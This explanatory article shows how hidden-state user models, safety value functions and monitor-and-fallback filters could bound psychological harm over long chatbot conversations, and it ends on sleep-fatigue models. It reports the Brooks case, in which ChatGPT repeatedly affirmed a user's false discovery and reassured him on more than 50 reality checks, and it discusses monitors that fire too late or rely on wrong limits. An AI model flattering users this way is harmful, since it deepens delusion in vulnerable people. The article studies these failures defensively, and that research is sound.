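# Latent-state user models for bounding harm over long interactions with AI

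## How a user can be modelled as a system with hidden states

A latent-state user model is a mathematical description of a person using an AI system over time. It represents the person by properties, such as fatigue, distress, trust or dependence, that change from one message to the next and cannot be observed directly. Each reply from the AI system may shift these properties slightly, and each message the person writes gives some evidence of their current state. Control engineers have long used similar models to work out whether an aircraft or a car can enter a state from which no manoeuvre can recover it. Researchers applying this method to conversational AI hope to compute in advance which states an assistant could bring about in a person, and to steer the assistant away from causing harmful ones.

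Assistants are usually checked one reply at a time. Modelling the user is meant to address a weakness in this method, because a person can be much worse off after several thousand exchanges (an exchange is one user message and the assistant's reply) even if no single reply would have alarmed a reviewer.

### The Brooks conversation

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto and had no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. The New York Times later obtained his whole conversation history and published an analysis, which also appeared as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. The conversation ran to more than 5,000 exchanges over 21 days and about 300 hours. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. By the end of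 the first week he was paying for a subscription. He later wrote to the US National Security Agency and telephoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, because he believed he had found a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but each time it reassured him.

He skipped meals, slept little and neglected his work. In an interview carried by WAER (2026), he said he had suicidal thoughts when the belief collapsed. He went into therapy. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he is suing OpenAI, claiming that its product caused the delusion and destroyed his reputation.

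Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who had studied how chatbots answer people in mental health crises, reviewed the conversation for the Times. He found the transcript "never that disturbing", although he thought the psychological harm was clear. A reviewer who searched it for threats, abuse or instructions for self-harm might well have found nothing wrong with most of it.

The individual replies also showed problems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission. His article *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety classifiers, programs that label pieces of text, repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released these classifiers two months before the conversation began. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025)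 reports that in one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on live conversations at the time. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025), Adler complains that the company had a working detector but had not connected it to anything that would act on its flags.

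A check for flattery in each reply would have flagged about nine messages in ten, too many to help decide when to step in. It would have given the same label to praise for the man's stray thought about number theory on the first evening and to praise two weeks later, when he had stopped eating properly and was warning intelligence agencies. The difference between those two messages is the condition of the person reading them.

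The history of the conversation changes the assistant's behaviour too. Brooks finally stopped believing in his discovery after he described it in a single message in a new chat with Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at close to 0%. Yet when the Times journalists gave excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation (fewer than 20 messages each) to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked for the next reply, both responded much as ChatGPT had. According to Nolan, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in longer chats.

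One case cannot show how often this happens. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues), a viewpoint article written mostly by psychiatrists, argues that the case belongs to a wider pattern in which people can deteriorate without any overtly unsafe text, through compulsive use, lost sleep, social withdrawal and a narrowing focus on the chatbot. Its evidence is clinical experience and published cases, and it calls for systematic surveillance to measure how common the pattern is. Its criticism of current testing is better supported. Most safety tests score a single reply or the last reply of a short script, and the newer multi-turn tests tend to use five turns, whereas the harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges.

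### Specifying outputs and specifying effects

A specification states precisely what conditions a system must meet. Most specifications now used for chatbots apply to outputs. They require every reply to belong to a permitted set, such as replies that contain no instructions for suicide, and anyone with the text can check whether it does. A specification of effects instead limits how the conversation affects the user, for example by requiring that their dependence on the assistant stay below some level for the next hundred exchanges.

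A chatbot's reply can be unobjectionable in itself and still lead to harm. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot recommends putting the food in a bowl, and the child later puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Recommending a microwave-safe bowl would have prevented the accident, but only someone who thought ahead to what the child might do next would have reason to prefer that reply. The paper therefore defines safety as the satisfaction of a person's critical needs at all times.

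Longer tests help but do not remove the difficulty. A chatbot may handle the first mention of suicidal thoughts well but become more accommodating as the user pushes back, as two interviewees describe in Psychiatric Times (2026). A multi-turn test catches this drift, which single-prompt tests miss, because it appears in the text. But the test still scores only text. Concluding from a sequence of permitted replies that a person will come to no harm requires a theory of how replies affect people. The user model supplies that theory, so the conclusion can be no more reliable than the model.

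### The two equations

The usual form of the theory is a pair of equations, in which t counts exchanges:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = g(x(t))

Here x is the user's hidden state (also called a latent state), which may be one number or a list of them. The assistant's reply is u, and w is disturbances, which are everything else that acts on the user between exchanges. The transition model f gives the next hidden state from the present one and the reply. The assistant observes y, such as the words of a message or the hour it arrives, and the observation model g links y to the hidden state. In many versions both models are probabilistic, so f gives the probability of each possible next state and g gives the probability of each observation in each state.

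In the Brooks case, the state x might contain his certainty about the discovery and his lack of sleep. The disturbances would include a friend of twenty years answering a screenshot with "You might be onto something!", the silence of the experts he wrote to, and his cannabis use. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, thought the cannabis use was significant, but Brooks, who had smoked for decades without trouble, did not. A modeller would still have to estimate its effect, or at least set a limit on it.

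*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sets out this way of describing people and AI systems in general terms. In its version, the visible signs may also depend directly on the reply and on the disturbance. The paper gives the AI system its own state and its own pair of equations, and joins the two systems into a coupled dynamical system. The assistant's output is the user's input, and the user's output becomes the assistant's input at the next step. The paper requires the user's state to respond to what the AI system does, so a recommender that only learns about a person with fixed tastes does not qualify, however sophisticated the learning.

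The smallest example models boredom. A viewer has an attention span x, half of which carries over from one video to the next, and each video of quality q adds q to it, so x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + q. The platform can measure watch time, which is q multiplied by x. If every video has quality 1, the attention span settles at 2 whatever its starting value. The example is too simple to be serious psychology, but it has the same parts as the larger models: a quantity that persists, an input from the AI system that changes it, and a measurement that reveals it indirectly.

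From here on, "hidden state" means the user's hidden state. Machine learning engineers also use the term for a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. These activations are hidden only in the sense that they are neither input nor output, and whoever runs the network can read all of them. Bajcsy and Fisac use separate symbols for the two kinds of state, and treat the network's internal state as, at best, the AI system's current representation of the whole situation, including the person. Even if researchers found a pattern of activations that tracked a user's distress, the pattern would be the network's estimate of the distress, which could be wrong.

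### Acting on an estimate

An assistant that cannot see the user's state must act on a guess about it. The standard mathematical framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a decision process, someone picks an action at each step and receives a reward or penalty. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters. "Partially observable" means that the decision-maker sees only signs of the state.

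The decision-maker therefore keeps a state estimate, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and revises it after every message. Technical papers call this estimate a belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant estimates a 10% chance that the user is in distress. The user then mentions not having eaten all day. If 30% of messages from distressed users contain such a remark and 5% of messages from other users do, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05), which is 40%. The transition model then predicts the probability of distress at the next exchange, given the assistant's reply, and the decision-maker revises that prediction after the user's next message. Planning in a POMDP means choosing replies according to the estimate, because the state cannot be observed directly.

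Two things can go wrong that are unrelated to computing power. First, the Markov condition fails if the modeller leaves relevant history out of the state. A state that records only today's dependence omits the fifty earlier reassurances, which may be what makes the fifty-first effective. Second, the signs may be uninformative. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write in much the same way while in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. If a sign is equally likely in two states, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, however many such signs are observed. Dean and colleagues accept that some models contain psychological quantities that are hard or impossible to observe. Data may still determine such a model indirectly, but only if the form of its equations allows it.

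Brooks's case again shows how widely assessments of the same user can differ. Vasan read his chat and concluded that he had shown signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist he began seeing in July, after the episode, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. These judgements may not contradict each other, since they were based on different evidence from different times. Even so, a classifier trained on Vasan's judgement would have a different observation model from one trained on the therapist's.

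### One state, one equation

Turning the model into a safety claim requires choosing a harmful set, which contains the hidden states the user must not enter, and a safety horizon, which is the number of future exchanges the claim covers. The reachable set contains every hidden state the user could be in after a given number of exchanges, under any sequence of replies and disturbances the model allows. The claim holds if the reachable set and the harmful set share no states at any point up to the horizon.

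All of this fits into an invented example with a single hidden state. Let x be dependence on the assistant, starting at 0, with harm at 1, and let

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + 0.05·u(t) + w(t)

The number u, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly a reply encourages dependence. The disturbance w can raise or lower dependence by at most 0.02. The persistence a is the share of current dependence that remains at the next exchange.

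One exchange can add at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. If every exchange adds that much, dependence after t exchanges is 0.07 × (1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a), which rises towards a ceiling of 0.07/(1 − a). With a = 0.90 the ceiling is 0.7, and dependence never exceeds it, however many exchanges there are and whatever the assistant replies. With a = 0.95 the ceiling is 1.4. The highest reachable state is then 0.99 after 24 exchanges and 1.01 after 25, so harm becomes reachable at exchange 25.

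| Persistence a | Ceiling on dependence | First exchange at which harm is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | never |
| 0.93 | 1.00 | never (approached, not reached) |
| 0.94 | 1.17 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 1.40 | 25 |
| 0.97 | 2.33 | 19 |
| 1.00 | none | 15 |

Every row meets the same output specification, u at most 1, and no reply moves the user more than a twentieth of the way to harm. Whether the effect specification holds depends on how quickly the user recovers between exchanges, which inspecting the replies would not reveal.

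Persistence (a) is also hard to measure in a short test. After five exchanges at full strength, the user with a = 0.90 has reached 0.29 and the user with a = 0.95 has reached 0.32, a difference that would be lost in the noise of any realistic questionnaire. Many current tests use only five turns. After 25 exchanges, the figures are 0.65 and 1.01, so a small error in estimating persistence leads to a large error in forecasts over long horizons.

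A cautious designer who knows only that persistence lies between 0.90 and 0.95 can take the worst case over that range. The range is then the user set, the collection of candidate user models that the claim must cover, which technical papers call the uncertainty set. The claim of permanent safety fails here because it does not hold for the most persistent candidate. A claim that covers 20 exchanges still holds, since even that candidate has reached only 0.90 by then. Widening the user set makes a claim more trustworthy but weaker. If the set is so wide that the only bound left is "the chance of harm is at most 100%", the claim is a vacuous guarantee, which is true but useless.

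Even when a user can reach a harmful state, the assistant may be able to prevent it through its choice of replies. If the assistant always gives its most protective reply (the fallback reply, here u = 0), the state of the user with a = 0.95 never passes 0.4. Keeping u at or below 0.6 is enough to hold that user's state below 1. Control theorists use the safety value function to determine whether some way of choosing replies keeps the user out of the harmful set under every allowed disturbance.

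### What sort of claim is being made

Safety statements in this field vary in strength. In the example, "With a = 0.90, dependence never passes 0.7" is a worst-case bound. It covers every sequence of replies and disturbances within the stated limits, but does not indicate how likely any of them is. The bound is therefore robust but often pessimistic. The user with a = 0.95, for instance, reaches harm at exchange 25 only if both the reply and the disturbance are at or very near their maximum in practically every exchange.

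A probability bound limits the chance of harm. Suppose that the disturbances average zero and are independent from one exchange to the next, while the assistant still encourages dependence as strongly as it can. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent bounded quantities, then puts the chance that the user with a = 0.95 comes to harm within 25 exchanges below 1 in 25,000, even though harm is reachable for this user. This bound relies on the disturbances being independent, which fails when, for example, a fortnight without proper sleep pushes the user in the same direction for hundreds of exchanges. If the disturbance stays at its maximum all that time, harm at exchange 25 is certain. The chance of harm also depends on the horizon. By exchange 100, this user's average dependence is 0.994, so ordinary noise is enough to push it past the harm threshold.

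Simulation estimates the rate of harm by running the model many times, or by having a language model play the user, and counting how often harm occurs. It needs no proof, so it can be used on models far too complicated for a proof. If 10,000 independent runs produce no harm, the standard 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3 in 10,000. That bound applies only to the simulated user and the replies that came up in the runs, and the runs may have missed a rarer and worse sequence of replies. With the persistence set at 0.90, no number of runs would show harm, so the count applies to real users only as far as somebody has checked that setting against real people.

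## A worst-case game between the assistant and the user

Protective replies were enough to keep the invented user with a persistence of 0.95 out of harm. Bajcsy and Fisac's framework is a general way to determine when an assistant can protect someone like this. It treats the conversation as a game in which the assistant chooses replies to keep the person safe, while an imaginary opponent chooses the person's actions to cause harm. The framework doesn't assume that users behave this way, but an assistant that can keep the person safe against this opponent can also protect every real person whose actions stay within the model's limits.

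Engineers who design collision avoidance for aircraft set limits on thrust and angle of attack, then look for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision whatever the other aircraft does within those limits. They likewise don't need to predict what the other pilot will do.

### What the assistant can know

The framework has three states. The world state covers outside facts, such as the user's bank balance or whether the bowl in the kitchen is metal. The hidden state is the user's internal state, here their beliefs and intentions. The assistant's internal state, z, is its summary of the interaction so far, such as a language model's encoding of the conversation. Because z doesn't fully determine the other two states, it stands for the set of all combinations of them that fit the evidence. The assistant has access only to z, so the game is played on z.

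Bajcsy and Fisac define safety in terms of critical needs, which they distinguish from values. An assistant may trade values off against one another, but it must never violate a need. Injury, financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm count as violations. Designers could write some needs as rules and draw others from the common sense that language models pick up in training. A user can also state a need directly, for example by mentioning a severe allergy. The assistant would have to infer the rest from the user's behaviour, such as signs that a topic touches on an old trauma.

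An assistant can avoid only harm it recognises, so the paper defines two harmful sets. The true set contains conditions of the world and the person. The inferred set contains the internal states z in which the assistant judges that harm may have happened, and the guarantee covers only this set. In Allan Brooks's case, an assistant that believed his discovery was genuine could have judged him to be far from harm for all 21 days, and its guarantee would have held while he skipped meals and lost sleep.

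### Deriving the safety value

The derivation starts from a safety margin ℓ(z), which measures how far z lies from the inferred harmful set and is negative inside it. A conversation's score is the lowest margin it reaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards, so many good outcomes could offset a catastrophic one.

The opponent picks the user behaviour that makes the score as low as possible. The assistant picks the rule for choosing replies whose worst score is highest. The result is the safety value function:

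V(z) = max (over reply rules) min (over allowed user behaviour) min (over t ≥ 0) ℓ(z(t))

Nobody can try out every rule over an endless conversation, but it is possible to work one exchange at a time. With no exchanges left, the value is simply the margin, so V₀(z) = ℓ(z). With one exchange left, the assistant picks a reply u, the opponent picks the worst allowed user action a, and the assistant's state moves to F(z, u, a). The score is the lower of the margin now and the margin there. The same reasoning gives the value for n + 1 exchanges from the value for n:

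Vₙ₊₁(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxᵤ minₐ Vₙ(F(z, u, a)) }

The formula includes the present margin ℓ(z) so that a later recovery cannot cancel harm that has already occurred. Each extra exchange gives the opponent another chance to cause harm, so values can fall from one round to the next but never rise. Once another round no longer changes the values, the same V appears on both sides of the formula and applies to conversations of any length. Control theorists call the result the Isaacs equation, after Rufus Isaacs, who worked on such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s.

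If V(z) is zero or more, the assistant has some way of replying that permanently keeps the user out of the harmful set, whatever the user does within the limits of the model. If V(z) is negative, then however the assistant replies, some user behavior that the model allows leads into the harmful set. The real user may never behave that way, so a negative value does not predict that harm will occur.

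Bajcsy and Fisac's own version of the equation averages over the new observations that might reach the assistant from outside the conversation. This weakens the guarantee. If two observations are equally likely and lead to values of 3 and −1, the average is 1, which looks safe although half the cases end in harm. To make the guarantee hold for every observation, a designer must also take the worst case over observations.

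### A game with four states

In this example, a user believes they have made a mathematical discovery and is in one of four states: curious, absorbed, convinced or harmed. After each message, the assistant either praises the idea or questions it. The user then either pauses for the night or continues. The states, margins and transitions are invented, and for now the assistant can tell which state the user is in.

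| State | Margin | After praise: pause / press on | After a question: pause / press on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 3 | curious / absorbed | curious / curious |
| Absorbed | 2 | absorbed / convinced | curious / absorbed |
| Convinced | 1 | convinced / harmed | absorbed / harmed |
| Harmed | −1 | harmed / harmed | harmed / harmed |

The calculation begins with the margins, which are 3 for a curious user, 2 for an absorbed user, 1 for a convinced user and −1 for a harmed user. In the first round, the convinced state's value drops from 1 to −1, because a convinced user who presses on comes to harm after either reply. The absorbed state's value stays at 2, because questioning guarantees 2, whereas praise can lead at worst to the convinced state, which had a value of 1 at the start of the round. The curious state's value stays at 3, because questioning guarantees 3.

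In the second round, the convinced state has its new value of −1, and praising an absorbed user now guarantees only −1. Questioning still guarantees 2, so no values change and the calculation stops at 3, 2, −1 and −1. The assistant can keep a curious or absorbed user safe indefinitely, but it cannot guarantee a convinced user's safety. That user is still unharmed and has a positive margin, so they would pass a check on their present condition.

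The safety of a reply also depends on what the assistant knows about the user's state. Suppose it can tell only that the user is either curious or absorbed. Praise might push an absorbed user into the convinced state, so the assistant has to question the idea in either case, and a curious user never receives praise for it. If the assistant cannot rule out that the user is already convinced, it has no safe reply.

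### Monitor, fallback and switch

An assistant that always chose the reply with the highest safety value would question the curious user every time, which would be safe but tiresome, because questioning guarantees a value of 3 and praise only 2. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose a safety filter, which intervenes only when the assistant's usual reply would make it impossible to guarantee safety.

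The filter has three parts. A fallback policy supplies a fallback reply for each state. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the user safe after the assistant's proposed reply. An intervention rule sends the proposed reply if it passes this check and otherwise sends the fallback reply. In the four-state game, the fallback is to question the user. The monitor passes praise for a curious user because at worst the user becomes absorbed, and questioning can still protect an absorbed user. It blocks praise for a user who is already absorbed.

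Control engineers call a filter least restrictive when it blocks only replies after which no policy could guarantee safety. An exact solution of the game yields such a filter. A filter with a weaker fallback must step in earlier, because it can only allow replies that keep the user in states where the fallback still works. If praise were the only fallback in the four-state game, no state would be safe, since three evenings of praise can take a curious user to harm.

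The paper's central theorem is that a filter keeps the interaction out of the inferred harmful set permanently if the conversation starts in a state that the monitor rates as safe under the fallback and the user's actions stay within the allowed set. The theorem places no limits on the assistant's ordinary behaviour, which is attractive because nobody would have to prove anything about a large language model's inner workings. But the guarantee then depends entirely on the monitor and the list of allowed actions.

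A driver-assist system that waits until the last safe moment to intervene may prevent a crash and still unsettle the driver, as d'Oleire Uquillas describes in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for assisted motor racing that intervenes more smoothly and shows the driver how strongly it is acting. It preserved drivers' sense of agency significantly better than a least-restrictive filter did. A chatbot that praises an idea for days and then abruptly starts questioning it would jolt the user in the same way, which could change the user's state. The transition model would have to include that effect.

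### Which actions the opponent may use

The game has to limit what the user can do. If the user could do anything, they could do something disastrous in every state and after every reply, so every value would be negative and the safe set would be empty. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore give the model a set of allowed human actions, which depends on z. The widest set contains everything a person could do. A narrower one might leave out reckless acts, such as knowingly doing something harmful. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest prompting a language model for varied hypothetical reactions to help fill in the set.

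Physics limits what a pilot can make an aircraft do, because no pilot can exceed the thrust of the engines. Nothing comparable limits what a person does after closing a chat window, so the designer has to choose the limits, and a wrong choice does more damage than one might expect. Suppose the designer of the four-state game assumes that a convinced user always pauses when the assistant questions them. This assumption removes one of the opponent's moves and changes the values as follows.

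| State | Value, all moves allowed | Replies that pass | Value, restricted user | Replies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 3 | both | 3 | both |
| Absorbed | 2 | question only | 2 | both |
| Convinced | −1 | none | 1 | question only |
| Harmed | −1 | none | −1 | none |

The assumption concerns only convinced users, but it also changes how the assistant treats absorbed ones. Because the filter now treats the convinced state as recoverable, it allows praise that it used to block. The restricted filter can therefore let a real user become convinced and then fail to protect them if they press on after being questioned. The original filter would have kept this user safe by never letting them become convinced.

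Work on driving gives some idea of how large this effect can be. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a filter that narrows the allowed actions during the interaction. In the paper's simulation, a self-driving car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider. The car keeps a state estimate over these types and over nine possible destinations. When the probability of a type falls below a threshold (0.2 for pedestrian against Segway rider), the filter stops defending against the movements that only that type would make.

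In 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause accidents, this filter kept the car safe 94.3% of the time, and the car completed its task in 99.8% of trials. With a filter that did no such inference, the rates were 77.7% and 37.6%. The second filter was more cautious but less safe. Both were neural-network approximations, and a network that must defend against everything can defend poorly. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) also reports that such inference reduces excessive caution in driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

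The car is much less safe when its inference is wrong. The person moved outside the inferred limits in 475 of 20,000 further trials, and 338 of those (about 71%) ended unsafely, compared with about 0.5% of the remaining trials. The trained opponent had also learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car's estimate close to even. Vulnerable users can have the same effect on a chatbot without being deceptive, since some of the patients at highest risk say very little, as Morrin and colleagues observed.

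Hu turns the trial counts into a statistical certificate, but the certificate applies only to one fixed opponent, not to every allowed one. It also assumes that the filter's interventions leave the general pattern of interactions unchanged. That assumption would fit poorly with a chatbot whose purpose is to change how the conversation goes.

The most obvious objection to worst-case human models is that they make a system too cautious to be useful. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge this problem in robotics, where rigidly pessimistic limits have often made robots timid even in ordinary encounters. They propose narrower limits but leave open how to use data to learn limits that are pessimistic enough but not excessively so. One could also bound a probability instead of the worst case, as the planner in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) does.

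The paper defends the worst case on the grounds that the assistant need not work out how likely each behaviour is, so unusual people count as much as typical ones. This is an advantage in mental health, where the people most at risk are a minority in any dataset. The paper also argues that worst-case predictions are harder to exploit for manipulation, because they do not single out what a given person will probably do. This argument seems weaker, because a manipulative assistant could run the same calculation the four-state assistant uses to avoid praising an absorbed user, and learn from it that praise is the way to make that user convinced.

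### Learning the value function from text

A game with four states is small enough to write out on a page. According to Hu, exact methods that divide the state space into a grid become impractical beyond seven dimensions, and a language model represents a short description of a road as hundreds of thousands of numbers. Any filter for a chatbot must therefore approximate the value function.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a filter called ReGuard, a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) trained further by reinforcement learning in simulators. A language model normally outputs a score for every possible next token, or fragment of text. In ReGuard, each score instead estimates the safety value if the model writes that token next. The margin changes only when a reply is complete and the simulator has computed its effect. Training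 then passes the consequences back to earlier tokens and replies. The same network provides both the monitor, which uses the sign of the scores, and the fallback, which uses the highest-scoring reply.

Pandya and colleagues' formulation differs from the game because it takes the maximum over the assistant's replies without an opponent who minimises. They mention the worst-case version only in a footnote. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that including an opponent can be difficult because two learners training against each other can oscillate as each keeps adapting.

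The other change is a discount. The undiscounted equation can have several solutions. In the four-state game, a value of −1 in every state also satisfies it, so a learning procedure that does not start from the margins may settle on the wrong answer. ReGuard's basic update mixes in a little of the immediate margin, with a discount factor γ of 0.99:

Q(z, u) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(next) + γ·min{ ℓ(next), max Q(next) }

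Q(z, u) is the value of giving reply u in state z, and "next" means the state that follows. This version has a single solution, but it gives distant harm less weight. Suppose a user's margin is 1 until exchange n, when harm is certain and the margin falls to −1. Working backwards gives Q = 1 − 2 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which is positive from n = 70 onwards. A monitor that checks the sign of Q would then approve a reply even if harm was certain at the seventieth exchange. This hardly matters in a shopping task that ends after five clicks, but a monitor for a conversation as long as Brooks's would need a discount factor much closer to 1.

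In the main test, a language model steers a simulated car past two obstacles by reading a written description and choosing left, right or straight on. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a "privileged" filter that reads the car's true position, general-purpose models asked to act as filters, and "myopic" models trained on a judge's verdicts on individual actions. The table gives the results when each drives on its own.

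| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged filter | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, verdicts based on the privileged filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, verdicts from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the privileged filter using only text. Its monitor was weaker than its steering. The monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's own fallback then failed to recover, because it overestimated what the fallback could do. For a safety monitor, missing a dangerous action is a more serious error than raising a false alarm. GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a strong model would do with more reasoning.

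In the shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o both succeeded on 87.5% of the starting carts, compared with 62.5% for the small model ReGuard was trained from. There were eight starting carts, so the improvement is only two carts.

A further driving test shows why the monitor has to raise the alarm while the fallback can still prevent a crash. Pandya and colleagues retrained LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, to detect actions that would cause an immediate crash, and paired it with the myopic driver that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time on its own. The pair did not do substantially better than the unprotected agents, because by the time the classifier raised the alarm, even a good driver could no longer avoid the obstacle. ReGuard intervened early enough for its fallback to work and had the highest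 success rate with every base model tested.

Results for other predictive filters are more mixed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had language models forecast the consequences of an agent's next action. Blocking actions forecast to turn out badly helped all four agent models keep to safety rules in digital office tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. In simulated household tasks, however, one model completed more tasks safely and the other three completed slightly or clearly fewer. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks. Some of the gains survived when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, which suggests that having to stop and reconsider accounted for part of the improvement. These forecasters are not trained value functions, so the study does not test ReGuard's method. Still, the forecasts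 got worse further ahead, even within the study's limit of six actions, which is discouraging for user models.

### A simulated driver who takes advice

Only one of ReGuard's three tasks includes a person whom the assistant's words affect. In it, the assistant gives spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One version of the driver has no particular character. The other follows advice only if it sounds urgent and otherwise does something different from what the assistant recommends. With ReGuard's advice at every step, the plain driver reached the goal safely in 84.9% of runs, compared with 82.4% with the untrained model's advice. The driver who needed urgency did so in 53.3% and 42.9% of runs, respectively. When ReGuard gave advice only if it classified the driver's intended action as unsafe, failures fell from 54.7% without advice to 25.4%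 for the plain driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% for the driver who needed urgency.

The test was easier than it sounds because the prompt gave the assistant the correct steering choice and revealed that the driver would respond only to urgency. The assistant only had to find the right wording, and it learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. A real driver might come to ignore constant urgent warnings, or grow anxious and drive worse. The simulated driver could do neither. Its character was fixed, and its prompt contained only the present situation and the latest piece of advice, so it had no hidden state that the advice could change.

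In the three tasks, harm meant hitting an obstacle, leaving the road or exceeding the budget, and no task's harmful set included a psychological state. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for ReGuard, although they note that statistical tests could provide one afterwards. They also say the method needs a simulator that reports safety outcomes reliably, and that each filter works for only one fixed specification.

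Both laboratories have since worked on related problems. Bajcsy's Intent Lab at CMU lists a 2026 paper on AnySafe, a method for changing a robot filter's safety constraint while the robot is running. Fisac's Safe Robotics Lab announced in April 2026 that a language-processing conference had accepted Kaiqu Liang's work on hindsight simulation, in which evaluators judge a chatbot's reply after seeing a simulation of its consequences. A driving simulator can compute the distance to the nearest obstacle after every action. To train a filter against distress or dependence, researchers would need a simulator that scores the user's condition just as reliably after every reply, and building one requires measurements of how real people change.

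## Operator fatigue and trust: two models fitted to experiments

Researchers have made measurements of this kind for two hidden states: the fatigue of people who work long or irregular hours, and the trust people place in a machine. This work began well before chatbots, but it uses the same pair of equations, with parameters fitted to experiments.

### Sleep pressure over one long shift

Models of fatigue usually start from the two-process model of sleep regulation, which Alexander Borbély published in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, which rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, which makes it easier to stay awake at some hours than at others. In 1984 Daan, Beersma and Borbély added an upper threshold of sleep pressure, at which a person falls asleep, and a lower one, at which the person wakes.

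Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, set out the mathematics. Let H be sleep pressure, on a scale where it approaches 1 in someone who never sleeps. With time in hours,

dH/dt = (1 − H)/18.2 while awake

dH/dt = −H/4.2 while asleep

The time constants, 18.2 and 4.2 hours, set the pace. In 18.2 hours awake, H covers about 63% of its remaining distance to 1, and in 4.2 hours asleep it loses about 63% of its value. Stepping forward one hour at a time gives

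H(t+1) = 0.947·H(t) + 0.053 while awake

H(t+1) = 0.788·H(t) while asleep

The multipliers 0.947 and 0.788 have the same role as persistence in the invented model of dependence, where a small change in persistence determined whether harm was reachable, so their source matters. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* traces the two time constants behind them to a study of eight healthy people, and says they are within a standard deviation of the values in a more recent study.

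Suppose an alarm wakes a train driver at 07:00, when her sleep pressure is 0.17, and she works from 19:00 until 07:00 the next morning. The upper threshold averages 0.67, and the body clock moves it up and down by 0.12. For the table, we assume the clock follows a simple wave with its low point at 06:00, a typical time for young adults.

| Time | Hours awake | Sleep pressure | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
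| 19:00 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 00:00 | 17 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 03:00 | 20 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 07:00 | 24 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

She reaches the threshold at about midnight. After that, in Skeldon and Dijk's interpretation, staying awake takes extra effort, and the effort grows until morning. The falling threshold contributes slightly more to this growth than the rising sleep pressure, so a model based only on hours awake would miss about half of it.

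If she falls asleep at 08:00, her sleep pressure takes about 6.5 hours to return to 0.17. After an ordinary day of nearly 17 hours awake, it would have taken 5.8 hours. By this estimate, eight extra hours awake add about 40 minutes to her sleep.

Slow brain waves during sleep are stronger when sleep pressure is high, so measuring them gives an estimate of sleep pressure. The thresholds have no known physiological counterpart. Their levels and the amplitude of the circadian rhythm were chosen to reproduce the hours when people sleep.

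### From a schedule to a performance score

An employer wants to know how well someone will work, which sleep pressure alone does not predict. Biomathematical fatigue models add the step from sleep pressure to performance. One of the best known is SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness), which grew out of US military research. *Fatigue Models for Applied Research in Warfighting* (Hursh, Redmond and colleagues, 2004) describes it in detail.

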